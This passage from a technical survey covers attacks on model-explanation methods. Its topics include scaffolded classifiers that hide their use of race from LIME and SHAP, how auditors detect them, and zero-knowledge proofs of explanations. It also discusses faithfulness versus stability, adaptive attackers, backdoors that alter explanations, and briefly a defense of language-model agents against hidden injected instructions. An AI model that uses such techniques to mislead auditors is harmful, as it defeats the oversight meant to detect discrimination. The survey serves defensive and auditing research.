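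If 4.25% of pairs are contradictory, an auditor needs to test about 106 for a 99% chance of finding a contradiction. For sex and marital status alone, the auditor needs about 1,700. Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555 for a 99% chance, but those counts correspond to 99.9%. A professional auditor could test that many pairs, but an individual customer could not, especially if the service blocks users who send many queries. Finding no contradiction doesn't prove that none exists, because that would require searching the whole input space.

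The networks in this test used the sensitive features only as much as ordinary training led them to. The scaffolded models of Slack and colleagues should fail much sooner. Suppose an auditor takes a real court record and changes only race. If the detector classifies both versions as real, the decisions always differ. If it flags one version as synthetic, that version gets the decoy's answer, and the decisions still differ about half the time. The model's use of race stays hidden only if the detector flags both versions, and a record that differs from a real one only in race will rarely look synthetic.

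Matched pairs may therefore be a better first test for a scaffolded model than any repaired explainer. But they reveal only direct use of a feature, so a lender that uses an applicant's neighborhood as a substitute for race would pass.

### How many records does a consistency check need?

Without the ability to send queries, an auditor can still pool the decisions and explanations that many customers received and check whether they fit together. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out how much data this takes. They treat an explanation at $x$ as a region around $x$ plus a simple rule that is supposed to imitate the model inside it. For LIME and gradient methods, the rule is linear. The local loss is the share of real cases in the region for which the rule and the model disagree:

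$$L(x) = \Pr\big[g_x(x') \ne f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $R_x$ the region and $g_x$ the simple rule. The auditor wants to estimate how often the local loss exceeds an acceptable level $\gamma$.

This loss detects scaffolding. On COMPAS, LIME's explanation attributes the model's decisions to the decoy, but its decisions on real defendants depend on race. The explanation matches the model's decisions for only about half of the real defendants in the region, so the loss is close to ½. But an auditor can measure the loss only if other real defendants fall inside the region.

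The analysis depends mainly on the locality $\lambda$, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. If $\lambda$ is 1%, a sample of 10,000 records puts about 100 or more in each region, which is plenty. If $\lambda$ is one in a million, the smallest regions in that sample will usually contain only the person who received the explanation.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. For any auditing method there is a model and an explainer for which fewer records leave at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate. A simple method comes close to matching this limit. It splits the records into two groups and uses the second to check the explanations in the first, and it needs on the order of

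$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

records, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the errors the auditor will accept.

Many commonly used explanations are extremely local. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with $d$ features in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. If a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere covers a region wide enough to include parts of several spheres, it is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in that region, because no straight boundary can separate those parts. A region small enough to avoid this contains at most a share $3^{1-d}$ of the data. That is at most one case in about 20,000 with 10 features, and one in 94 billion with 24, the number in Le Merrer and Trédan's German Credit data.

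If the accepted error is 1% and the locality is one in 94 billion, the constants in the proof imply that even 4.8 million records can be too few.

The spheres are an artificial example, and auditing may be easier on real tables. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that Anchors, an explainer that looks for the widest region where the model's decision is constant, can be audited on tables with few features. Their conclusion that groups of users can never audit explanations therefore goes further than their theorems. It seems right for photographs, because hardly any other natural image would fall into the region that a saliency map describes.

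The definition doesn't cover SHAP, because a SHAP explanation doesn't come with a clear region or local rule. An explanation that passes the check can still mislead, even though its rule matches the model's decisions locally.

An auditor who can send queries could fill an empty region with synthetic records, but a scaffolded model's detector is built to flag such records, and the model may then answer them by a different rule. Real records avoid this problem but are too rare in a small region. Matched pairs reduce this tradeoff, because each query differs from a real record in only a few values.

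Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need access to the model itself, as do Schneider and colleagues, who want legislation to guarantee it. Owners often resist giving access because they regard the model as a trade secret.

### Proving that the explanation is genuine

Le Merrer and Trédan had suggested turning to cryptography, which makes it possible to check a computation without seeing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this for LIME with two standard tools. A commitment is a short string that the owner publishes in advance. It reveals nothing about the model's weights, but the owner can't later produce different weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing the private data used.

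A bank using ExpProof gives each customer a decision, an explanation and a proof. The proof shows that the model the bank committed to made the decision, and that the stated version of LIME, run on the same model, produced the explanation. This rules out attacks that use a different model for the explanation. The bank also can't choose convenient synthetic queries, because a public formula generates them from two random numbers, one that the bank commits to in advance and one that the customer supplies.

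Proofs of this kind are slow, so Yadav and colleagues check an answer instead of recalculating it where checking is easier. LIME has to find the linear model with the smallest error. The proof supplies a second set of numbers from which anyone can calculate a lower limit on the smallest possible error, so it doesn't need to repeat the search. If the error of the bank's solution is close to that limit, the solution must be close to the best one.

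With 300 synthetic queries per explanation, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most 13 KB. A variant that first searches for the nearest point where the decision changes, and explains the model there, took 4.85 minutes. The computer had 64 processors and 256 GB of memory, though the code was not specially written to use the processors in parallel.

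These times are for very small neural networks, with two layers of 16 units, on three tables with 14 to 23 features. Converting the weights to a format the proof system accepts also lowered accuracy by about 1%. A proof has to cover the model's answer to each query, and Carmichael and Scheirer ran LIME with 5,000 queries, so larger models and standard settings would take considerably longer.

ExpProof doesn't rule out a scaffolded model. The detector, the discriminatory rule and the harmless rule together form one fixed function, and the owner can commit to that function like any other. The proof correctly shows that LIME queried the function 300 times and fitted the best linear model to its outputs. Nearly all of those outputs came from the harmless rule, so the customer gets a valid proof of a misleading explanation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent manipulation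 built into the model.

A commitment would still help an auditor who uses the other methods. Owners could no longer show the auditor one model and use another on customers, or switch models after the audit. A fixed function also can't depend on who is asking or which queries came before, so an owner who wanted to use the harmless rule irregularly would have to choose when to use it from the input alone, and the same input would always get the same answer.

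Yadav and colleagues point to zero-knowledge proofs of training, which other researchers have begun to develop, as a way to rule out scaffolding. Such a proof would show that the committed weights came from running a stated training procedure on committed data. A model assembled by hand from a detector and two rules could not pass. Someone would still have to check the training data and objective for manipulation, because an owner can also train a network to make biased decisions with innocent-looking explanations.

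## Is a more stable explanation still a true one?

A cryptographic proof can show that a model's owner ran LIME correctly, but not that the explanation is true. An honest owner can still mislead people by adopting a defense that makes explanations more stable but less accurate. An explanation that is the same for every input is perfectly stable, so a defense must also keep explanations faithful to the model. Faithfulness is harder to measure than stability because nobody knows the correct attribution for a deep network.

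### How researchers test faithfulness

Most tests change the input and check whether the output reacts as the scores predict. Yeh and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called infidelity:

$$\text{INFD}(a) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top a - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $a$ is the attribution and $I$ is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, such as the values of a few features. The attribution predicts that the output will drop by $I^\top a$, and the actual drop is $f(x) - f(x - I)$. Lower infidelity is better.

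Suppose the network is $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the input is (0.9, 0.1), and the tester sets the first feature, the second or both to zero with equal probability. The plain gradient (1, 0) predicts drops of 0.9, 0 and 0.9. The actual drops are 0.8, 0 and 0.9, because the output is still 0.1 when only the first feature is set to zero. The infidelity is therefore $0.1^2/3$, or about 0.003.

Two other common tests, deletion and insertion, use only the order of the attribution scores. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the model's score for the predicted class. If the map is faithful, the class score falls quickly, so a low average is good. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a high average is good. Gan and colleagues divide both averages by the class score for the complete image, then subtract the deletion result from the insertion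 result to get an overall score.

Some researchers use gradient matching instead, which removes nothing from the input. It measures the squared distance between an attribution and the plain gradient.

### A stable map of an unstable network

At (0.9, 0.1), β-smoothing with $\beta = 1$ gives the second feature 31% of the credit, although the network ignores that feature there. For any $\beta$, the share is

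$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{0.8\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 10$ it falls to 0.03%. The table compares both settings with the plain gradient, both here and at (0.50, 0.49), where the gradient is about to flip. Infidelity uses the same three removals as before.

| Attribution | Infidelity at (0.50, 0.49) | Infidelity at (0.9, 0.1) | Distance from gradient at (0.50, 0.49) | Distance from gradient at (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
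| Plain gradient | 0.080 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.039 | 0.003 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.039 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

Near the flip, smoothing halves the infidelity. The plain gradient gives all the credit to the first feature, but removing that feature lowers the output only to 0.49, so one of the gradient's three predictions is wrong by 0.49. The smoothed scores have two errors of about half that size. Infidelity squares the errors, so these two add up to about half as much as the single larger one. But smoothing scores worse on gradient matching, because it moves the attribution furthest from the gradient at this point.

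The two measures agree far from the flip. Softplus with $\beta = 10$ adds almost no infidelity, while $\beta = 1$ raises it to about ten times that of the plain gradient. Deletion and insertion can't reveal this error because all three attributions rank the first feature above the second.

The 31% would be correct if the owner also used the softplus copy for predictions. An owner can therefore keep an unstable network and publish a stable map of a different one, or make the network itself stable and explain it accurately. The second option changes the predictions. With softplus units, the output of this small network can exceed the original output by up to $(\ln 2)/\beta$, which is 0.69 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.07 for $\beta = 10$.

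Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, study the same problem in image classifiers. ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, so a faithful gradient map looks grainy. Smoothing methods replace the network with a surrogate, and the paper measures the resulting distortion, which it calls the "explanation gap". It also regularizes the network's use of fine detail, which changes the network as well as the explanation.

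### When does stability cost faithfulness?

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model already gives robust explanations. They also prove that combining a non-robust model with a smoothing kernel gives strictly more robust explanations. However, they argue that an explainer can become less faithful as it becomes more robust, and they prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. Their experiments on six explainers and four network architectures support the theory.

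"Free" leaves out what it takes to obtain a robust model, which often includes losing some accuracy. Steady predictions also don't guarantee steady gradient maps. The model $g(x) = x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, so its predictions are about as steady as those of $x$ itself. But its gradient, $1 + \cos(1000x)$, swings from 2 to 0 when the input moves by about 0.003. This fits the mixed results of adversarial training, which made maps less stable on the house-number photographs. The bounds of Lin, Covert and Lee showed a much closer link between steady predictions and steady explanations when the explainer compares outputs, as KernelSHAP does.

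SmoothGrad moves further from the plain gradient as the noise increases. At (0.9, 0.1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 almost never makes the second feature the larger one, so SmoothGrad gives it about 0.01% of the credit. With a standard deviation of 1, the second feature is larger in 29% of the noisy copies and gets 29% of the credit. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) reports the same trend on standard image data sets. However, the stability gained there is to the randomness of training, not to changes in the input.

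Yeh and colleagues argue that the trade-off isn't inevitable. They prove that, under certain conditions,

$$\text{INFD}(\text{smoothed}) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \text{average INFD of the unsmoothed explanation nearby}$$

$C_1$ is small when the model's response to removals varies little across the neighborhood relative to the explanation's error there. $C_2$ is the share of the explanation's squared error that remains after averaging, and it never exceeds 1. If $C_1 = 0.01$ and $C_2 = 0.5$, smoothing cuts the infidelity to at most 62.5% of the neighborhood average. The bound is uninformative once $C_1$ reaches ¼. Smoothing therefore helps when the explanation varies more than the model, as at (0.50, 0.49), where about half of the gradient's squared error remains.

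This doesn't contradict Tan and Tian's theorem, which uses a different measure of faithfulness. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük et al., 2024) shows that their measure is equivalent to gradient matching when the perturbations are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. Under gradient matching, the plain gradient is perfect by definition, so smoothing can't improve on it. Whether smoothing reduces faithfulness depends on whether the user wants the model's exact local slope or a prediction of what happens when features are removed.

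The experiments by Yeh and colleagues mostly favor moderate smoothing. The table shows their results with and without SmoothGrad. Except in the first row, the scores are multiplied by the pixel values.

| Data set and explainer | Max-sensitivity, without | Max-sensitivity, with | Infidelity, without | Infidelity, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
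| ImageNet, gradient | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation | 1.09 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Yeh and colleagues say that SmoothGrad improved both sensitivity and infidelity in every case, but two of these results are ties. On ImageNet, smoothing roughly halved sensitivity and left infidelity almost unchanged, which is still a good result.

The same experiments show that the explainer with the lowest infidelity can also be the least stable. Yeh and colleagues designed Square to have the lowest infidelity when the tester removes square patches. On ImageNet, it had by far the lowest infidelity of the seven explainers tested (0.04) but also the highest max-sensitivity (1.33). On MNIST, it had the lowest score on both measures.

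### Advice that can't be continuous

A refused applicant often wants to know what to change. Fokkema and colleagues proved in 2023 that an attribution method can't, in general, be continuous and also always point such people toward a change that works. A method is continuous if its scores change as little as you like when the input changes little enough.

Suppose an insurer covers couriers who work at most 10 hours a week or at least 30, and refuses everyone in between. A courier can change their hours by up to 12. The attribution gives hours a single score, where positive means the courier should work more and negative means they should work less. Couriers who work more than 10 but fewer than 18 hours can get down to 10 but not up to 30, so their score must be negative. Those who work more than 22 but fewer than 30 can get up to 30 but not down to 10, so their score must be positive. A continuous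 score must therefore be zero somewhere from 18 to 22 hours. A courier with that score gets no advice, even though they could get cover by working either less or more.

The conflict comes from people with two opposite options. If couriers could change their hours by at most 8, those working between 18 and 22 hours could not get cover. A score of zero would then be right for them, and the attribution could be continuous.

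The theorem is more than a technicality, even though a continuous score such as "hours minus 20" fails only the courier who works exactly 20 hours. Couriers on 19.9 and 20.1 hours still get opposite advice, and the score jumps from −1 to 1 once an auditor scales attributions to length 1, as several stability measures do. An explainer that hid this jump would misrepresent the insurer's rule. Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and suggest returning several attributions where one isn't enough. The courier on exactly 20 hours would then learn that working either more or fewer hours would be enough.

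### Letting the user set the balance

SmoothGrad's noise level changes stability and faithfulness together, and Tadesse and colleagues found that changing it can affect both in unintuitive ways. Their own method, POE (Property Optimized Explanations), lets the user put a weight on each property and then finds the scores that minimize the weighted total. For two similar inputs $A$ and $B$ with gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$, a version with only two properties is

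$$\min_{a_A,\, a_B}\; \|a_A - g_A\|^2 + \|a_B - g_B\|^2 + \lambda \|a_A - a_B\|^2$$

The first two terms measure faithfulness by gradient matching, and the last measures stability. In the two-feature network, let $A$ be (0.50, 0.49) and $B$ be (0.49, 0.50). With $\lambda = 0$, their attributions are the gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1). With $\lambda = 1$ they are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67), and with $\lambda = 10$ they are about (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52). For a group of inputs near (0.9, 0.1), every gradient is (1, 0), so the attributions stay at (1, 0) for any $\lambda$, whereas β-smoothing with $\beta = 1$ gives the wrong attributions.

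The full method can also include smoothness (similar scores for similar features, such as neighboring pixels) and complexity (the sum of the absolute scores). If the owner knows all the inputs in advance, POE optimizes their scores directly. Otherwise it uses Gaussian process regression, which treats the gradients as noisy readings of an underlying explanation function and estimates that function everywhere.

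According to Tadesse and colleagues, no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the model is linear. But their formulas imply that linear models are no exception, because complexity is lowest when every score is zero, and those scores would not describe the model correctly.

The right balance between faithfulness, stability and smoothness depends on the task. In the cited user studies, people checking a model against regulations did better with faithful explanations, people answering "what if" questions did better with stable ones, and people looking for bias did better with smooth ones, so a fixed defense can't suit all of them. If an explicit weight sets the balance, an auditor can at least see how much accuracy the owner gave up.

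POE doesn't establish how stable an explanation is under attack, because its stability term compares the explanations of ordinary inputs, and an attacker can search for an input outside that comparison. Its main faithfulness term also misses features whose effect has leveled off, because the gradient misses them.

### What the defenses did to measured faithfulness

Gan and colleagues tested MeTFA, the median-based defense, on 1,000 images with VGG-16. They applied it to RISE, ScoreCAM (a relative of CAM) and IGOS, which searches for a small region that supports the prediction. They left out the plain gradient because it isn't designed to find supporting features, and LIME because its scores are only 0 or 1. Higher values are better in every column of the table.

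| Explainer | Overall score, without MeTFA | Overall score, with MeTFA | Robust overall score, without MeTFA | Robust overall score, with MeTFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| RISE | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| IGOS | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

MeTFA slightly lowered the ordinary overall score for ScoreCAM and RISE and raised it for IGOS. Gan and colleagues also introduced a robust score, calculated by running insertion and deletion on noisy copies of the image while keeping the same map. MeTFA raised this score for all three explainers.

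They suggest that the unsmoothed maps overfit "non-robust features", patterns that affect the network but that a little noise destroys. If so, that is a reason to doubt the robust score as a test of faithfulness, because an attribution should show the fragile patterns a network uses. A developer looking for weaknesses would especially want to see them. The robust score instead measures whether a map picks out pixels that keep supporting the prediction under noise.

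The noise was also heavy enough to distort the test. With MeTFA, the insertion part of the robust score was about 1.3 for ScoreCAM and RISE. A value above 1 means that, on average, partly restored noisy images got a higher class score than the full noisy image. The noise had probably damaged many of the predictions the maps were meant to explain.

The results on text were more consistent. Gan and colleagues applied MeTFA to LEMNA, an explainer for recurrent networks, on a classifier of toxic comments. MeTFA improved scores on the ordinary tests, which remove or keep the top words, and on versions of those tests that replace some of the words with synonyms.

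R2ET changes the network, so an ordinary faithfulness test shows only whether the new map describes the new network. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* applies three faithfulness measures from research on language models and concludes that R2ET's explanations are faithful. The paper also tests whether the defense preserves the original network's explanations. It retrains an ordinary network for at most ten passes through the data and stops if the top features or the accuracy drift too far from the original's. After this retraining, the version of R2ET without the Hessian penalty kept 100% of the top eight features under the ranking attack on both Adult and Bank and 97.8% on COMPAS, compared with 83% to 88% for the undefended networks. On Bank, neither the exact Hessian penalty nor the top-eigenvalue penalty could preserve both the original explanations and the accuracy.

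This is a useful check for an owner who has already approved a model based on its explanations. All three data sets have few features, so the result may not hold for images. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues), the final version of the R2ET paper, also treats both faithfulness and stability as requirements.

### Why the tests themselves are in dispute

*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) compared deletion and insertion on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Up to 45% of the pixels were removed or restored in steps of 5%, and the gaps were filled with the average color. The table ranks six explainers on an ordinary ResNet-18, with 1 as the most faithful.

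| Explainer | Deletion | Insertion | EvalAttAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Plain gradient | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Integrated Gradients ranked first on the deletion test and last on the insertion test, while Grad-CAM did the reverse. Grad-CAM did worse than removing pixels at random, but it was the only explainer that beat restoring them at random. A defender could therefore report a success by choosing the test that favors their explainer.

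Nielsen and colleagues blame the gaps left by replaced pixels, which create sharp contrasts absent from the training images. These contrasts may lower the network's accuracy even when the replaced pixels held no important information. Retraining the network on images with gaps avoids this, but then the test evaluates the attribution map on a different network from the one it was meant to explain.

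Their alternative, EvalAttAI, adds a tenth of the attribution map to the image instead of removing anything, repeats this several times, and measures how far the network's accuracy falls. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best across one data set of natural images and three of medical images. This was predictable, because for small steps the output changes fastest along the gradient. Nielsen and colleagues expected the plain gradient to win. EvalAttAI is a reasonable test of local sensitivity, but Integrated Gradients measures how much each feature contributed relative to a baseline, and ranking poorly on EvalAttAI doesn't mean that it measures those contributions badly.

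They also tested whether robust networks have more faithful explanations, using a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images and a Bayesian network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights. Neither had a consistent advantage across explainers and data sets, although the Bayesian network did better with the plain gradient. Yeh and colleagues, by contrast, report that adversarial training lowered both sensitivity and infidelity. The two papers studied different kinds of robustness, and infidelity is hard to compare between networks because, like the Hessian norm, it falls when a network's output is simply scaled down. Adversarial training tends to flatten a network's output, so some of the improvement may come from scale.

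Yeh and colleagues ran a small experiment on a task with a known answer. They trained two classifiers on images that showed a picture of a bird or a frog beside a caption. One classifier relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people then looked at explanations and guessed whether the model was using the picture or the caption. They were right 47% of the time with the plain gradient, 50% with SmoothGrad and 53% with Integrated Gradients, all close to chance. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimized infidelity for removing one half of the image. SmoothGrad had reduced the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but this didn't help people find the feature that mattered. Each percentage is based on only 32 answers.

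The winning explanation had an advantage because the experimenters knew which halves to remove. Infidelity always depends on how the tester changes the input, and this choice largely determines which explanation scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient has the lowest infidelity for tiny changes to single features, and that Shapley values have the lowest for the pattern of removals that KernelSHAP uses.

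When a scaffolded model leads KernelSHAP to rank a decoy above race, the misleading scores still have the lowest possible infidelity on KernelSHAP's own queries, so an auditor who used those queries to check the explanation would find nothing wrong. Realistic replacement values make this deception harder, but they can also give credit to a feature the model never uses.

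## What happens when the attacker knows the defense?

The RBF generator protected LIME perfectly on COMPAS but gave no protection once the model's owner had the same generator. Only a test against an adaptive attacker could have revealed this weakness.

### How defenses of predictions fell

Researchers first saw defenses fail against attackers who knew how they worked in research on protecting predictions. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses newly accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the network's gradients useless for finding an attack, although damaging inputs still existed nearby. New attacks that worked around this broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defenses, even though the designers had tried to test them against attacks tailored to each defense.

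This problem also affects explanations. A ReLU network's gradient map is constant within each linear piece. In the two-feature network $\max(x_1, x_2)$, no tiny change to the input (0.50, 0.49) alters the map, but lowering the first feature and raising the second by 0.01 reverses it. A search that follows the map's derivatives finds no direction to move in, so a test based on it would wrongly show a perfectly stable map. Ivankay and colleagues avoided this by using the second derivatives of softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, in their search.

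Random defenses can also look stronger than they are. In that network, a SmoothGrad map averaged over ten noisy copies of the input has a random error about four times as large as the shift that the attacker's move causes, so an attack that judges its progress from one such map mostly follows noise. Averaging over 1,000 copies cuts the error to a tenth and makes the shift detectable, so the noise protects only against an attacker with little computing power.

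The problem persists in newer fields, such as defending language-model agents against instructions hidden in the material they read. *AttriGuard* (2026) does this by working out what caused each action. It warns that testing against a fixed set of attacks can substantially overestimate robustness, so it gave an adaptive attacker 200 attempts per case. It also warns against judging a defense by the median number of attempts an attacker needs, because that figure counts only the cases where the attacker succeeded. A defense that fails in 2 of 100 cases, after three attempts each, has a median of 3, so it looks less robust than one that fails in 90 cases after 20 attempts each, which has a median of 20.

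### What a sound test states

A reader needs five pieces of information to judge a test of an explanation defense:

- **What the attacker sees.** The term "white-box" doesn't settle this. For Saito and colleagues it means that the attacker has the explainer's query generator, while in most work on saliency maps it means access to the network's weights.
- **What the attacker may change.** β-smoothing, for example, looks much weaker once the attacker may warp and recolor the image.
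- **How the attack handles randomness.** If the defense uses random noise, the attack should average over it, and the test should score the result on fresh noise.
- **Whether the attack targets the defended explanation.** It should also have as much freedom and computing time as the attack on the undefended one. Rieger and Hansen's comparison of an average with single explainers may have fallen short of this.
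- **Whether the explanation is still faithful.** Stability scores can't show this.

### Three threat models and one overused phrase

Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) sort attacks on explanations by what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls the inputs may be able to change a whole image slightly or only a small region of it, or may need one change that works on many images. An attacker who controls the model may adjust its weights or replace it. An attacker who controls the whole system, including the code that produces the explanation, can show users the explanation of a different, harmless model.

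The systematization also distinguishes two ways for a manipulated model to pass as normal. It can match the accuracy of an unmanipulated model, or it can match its predictions, including its mistakes. The second condition is much stricter, since two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on 20% of inputs.

Researchers use the same or similar names for different kinds of robustness. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the eigenvalue penalty, call an explanation robust if its change is at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Ivankay and colleagues use almost the same name for the requirement that an explanation stay within a fixed distance of the original for nearby inputs that the model puts in the same class.

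A simple classifier shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose it chooses the larger of two features, and the explanation gives that feature all the credit. Moving from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.50) flips both the class and the explanation. Under the second definition, the explanation is perfectly robust, because changes that alter the class don't count. Under the first, it isn't robust however large a multiple is allowed, because an arbitrarily small step across the boundary reverses it. Both results are reasonable, since an explanation of a different decision should probably differ.

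The definitions also suit different attackers, and none protects against all of them. If the attacker is expected to alter the explanation but keep the prediction, the defender needs only the second definition. If the attacker may alter both, the defender needs a definition that also covers changes of class. But stable explanations help an attacker who wants to change the prediction unnoticed. If an altered scan turns a "cancer" verdict into "healthy" and the explanation map barely changes, the doctor sees nothing strange. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that requiring the map to change whenever the class does would help an attacker who wants to change both the prediction and the explanation.

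### How strong were the attackers?

Few explanation defenses had been tested against attempts to circumvent them when Baniecki and Biecek's 2023 survey called that threat "currently unexplored". The description was slightly too strong, because several designers had already attacked their own defenses, and Ajalloeian and colleagues had attacked other people's smoothing methods. Some defenses have still never faced an attack designed for them.

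The table lists the strongest attacker used against each defense in the tests described so far. The third column shows whether the attack targeted the defended explanation. "Sees the network" means the attacker has full access to the network's weights.

| Defense | Strongest attacker | Targeted? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-smoothing | Sees the network, may warp and recolor images | Yes | Maps came almost as close to the attacker's target as undefended ones |
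| SmoothGrad | Same | Yes | Maps came about as close as undefended ones, but the images changed more visibly |
| MeTFA | Designers' own adaptive attacker | Yes | Designers report that it still helped |
| Top-eigenvalue penalty | Sees the network, attacks the ranking (tables) | Yes | 76% to 91% of top features stayed, worse than no defense on two of three data sets |
| Softplus during training | Same | Yes | 95% to nearly 100% stayed, against 83% to 88% undefended |
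| High learning rate | Sees the network, ten search steps | Yes | ResNet-50 sensitivity of 0.10, against 0.61 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | Sees the network | Yes | 66% to 74% of top pixels stayed, against 8% to 54% undefended |
| ART | Sees the network, aims for a chosen map (CIFAR-10) | Yes | 71% stayed, against 32% with adversarial training |
| AdvAAT | Sees the network, same attack as in training | Yes | 77% to 90% stayed, against 8% to 43% undefended |
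| R2ET, closest pairs | Sees the network, attacks the ranking (CIFAR-10) | Yes | 78% stayed, against 67% undefended |
| Plain average of explainers | Knows the network, explainers and their shares | Yes | Correlation with the target rose by 0.54, against 0.74 to 0.81 for its members |
| Optimized weights for explainers | None, only random noise | No | More stable than the best single explainer |
| Smoothing certificates | Any attacker, for changes of length up to 0.03 to 0.22 | By proof | The guarantee holds, but ends far below the size of most attacks |
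| LIME with tree generator | Owner has the generator | Yes | Sensitive feature first for 100%, 92% and 0% of records on the three data sets |
| SHAP with tree generator | Owner has the generator | Yes | 20%, 0% and 0% |
| SHLIME | Owner prepared for LIME or SHAP | No | Modest gain on COMPAS |
| ManifoldShap | Owner's detector used the same region as the defense | No | Race first for most records |
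| RoT | Owner prepared for LIME or SHAP | No | Sensitive feature first for about 90% to 100% |
| CAD-Detect | Owner prepared for LIME or SHAP | No | Caught every attack, with almost no margin for LIME |

A "yes" in the third column is weaker evidence than it looks. For most of the training defenses, the attacker used one standard search method, which for AdvAAT was the same method the network had trained against. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* points out that these defenses don't guarantee that a different change of the same size would fail. The outcomes also come from different networks, data sets and attack sizes, so they can't be used to rank the defenses.

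*On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) studies defenses that train networks on manipulated explanations. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) describes a way to manipulate any trained model without knowing the data distribution.

That second result matters for audits because realistic queries work by confusing the owner's detector, and CAD-Detect looks for a separate rule on synthetic inputs. An attack that doesn't need to know what real data look like may not use a detector, in which case both defenses would do little against it. Yuan and Dasgupta prove that exact Shapley values can't detect their attack, but practical methods that only estimate Shapley values can, with varying success. Calculating Shapley values more exactly would therefore be worse for the auditor here.

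### When the attacker changes something other than the input

Input-side defenses do not cover several threats. A network's supplier can fine-tune its weights to produce misleading attribution maps, or plant a backdoor that changes the explanation only for inputs with a chosen pattern. Whoever runs SHAP can make a sensitive feature look unimportant by biasing the choice of background records, which supply the values SHAP substitutes for omitted features.

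Smoothing or averaging can't be expected to fix explanations from a network that an attacker has altered, because it starts from that network's outputs. Baniecki and Biecek found no defense that clearly addressed backdoors or poisoned data. *A View on Vulnerabilites* (Pachl, Langer and colleagues, 2025) still lists types of data, including time series and graphs, for which researchers have hardly tested explanations for weaknesses.

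It is also hard to say when altering a network's weights counts as an attack. Some developers add a training term that pulls a network's explanation map towards a region an expert has marked, hoping the network will stop relying on the background. Noppel and Wressnegger note that this closely resembles manipulation. The network may learn to use the marked region, or it may only learn to produce a map that highlights it.

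### Projecting the gradient onto the data

Anders and colleagues proposed tangent-space projection in 2020. It keeps only the part of a gradient that points along the data manifold.

Suppose two features are always equal in real data, and an honest model computes $f = x_1$. An owner can replace it with

$$\tilde f = x_1 + 10\,(x_2 - x_1) = -9x_1 + 10x_2$$

The added term is zero for every real record, so the two models agree on all of them. But the term changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (−9, 10), which makes the first feature appear to lower the prediction sharply. Real records differ from one another only along the direction (1, 1), and projecting either gradient onto that direction gives (½, ½).

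This works in general because two models that give the same output everywhere on the manifold must also have the same slope along it. The projection depends only on the data, so altering the model's weights can't change it. Noppel and Wressnegger therefore describe it as also effective against model manipulation. Anders and colleagues ran experiments on credit records and small images, with models from logistic regression to convolutional networks and explainers that included the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

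Like on-manifold Shapley values, the projection gives half the credit to a feature that the honest model ignores.

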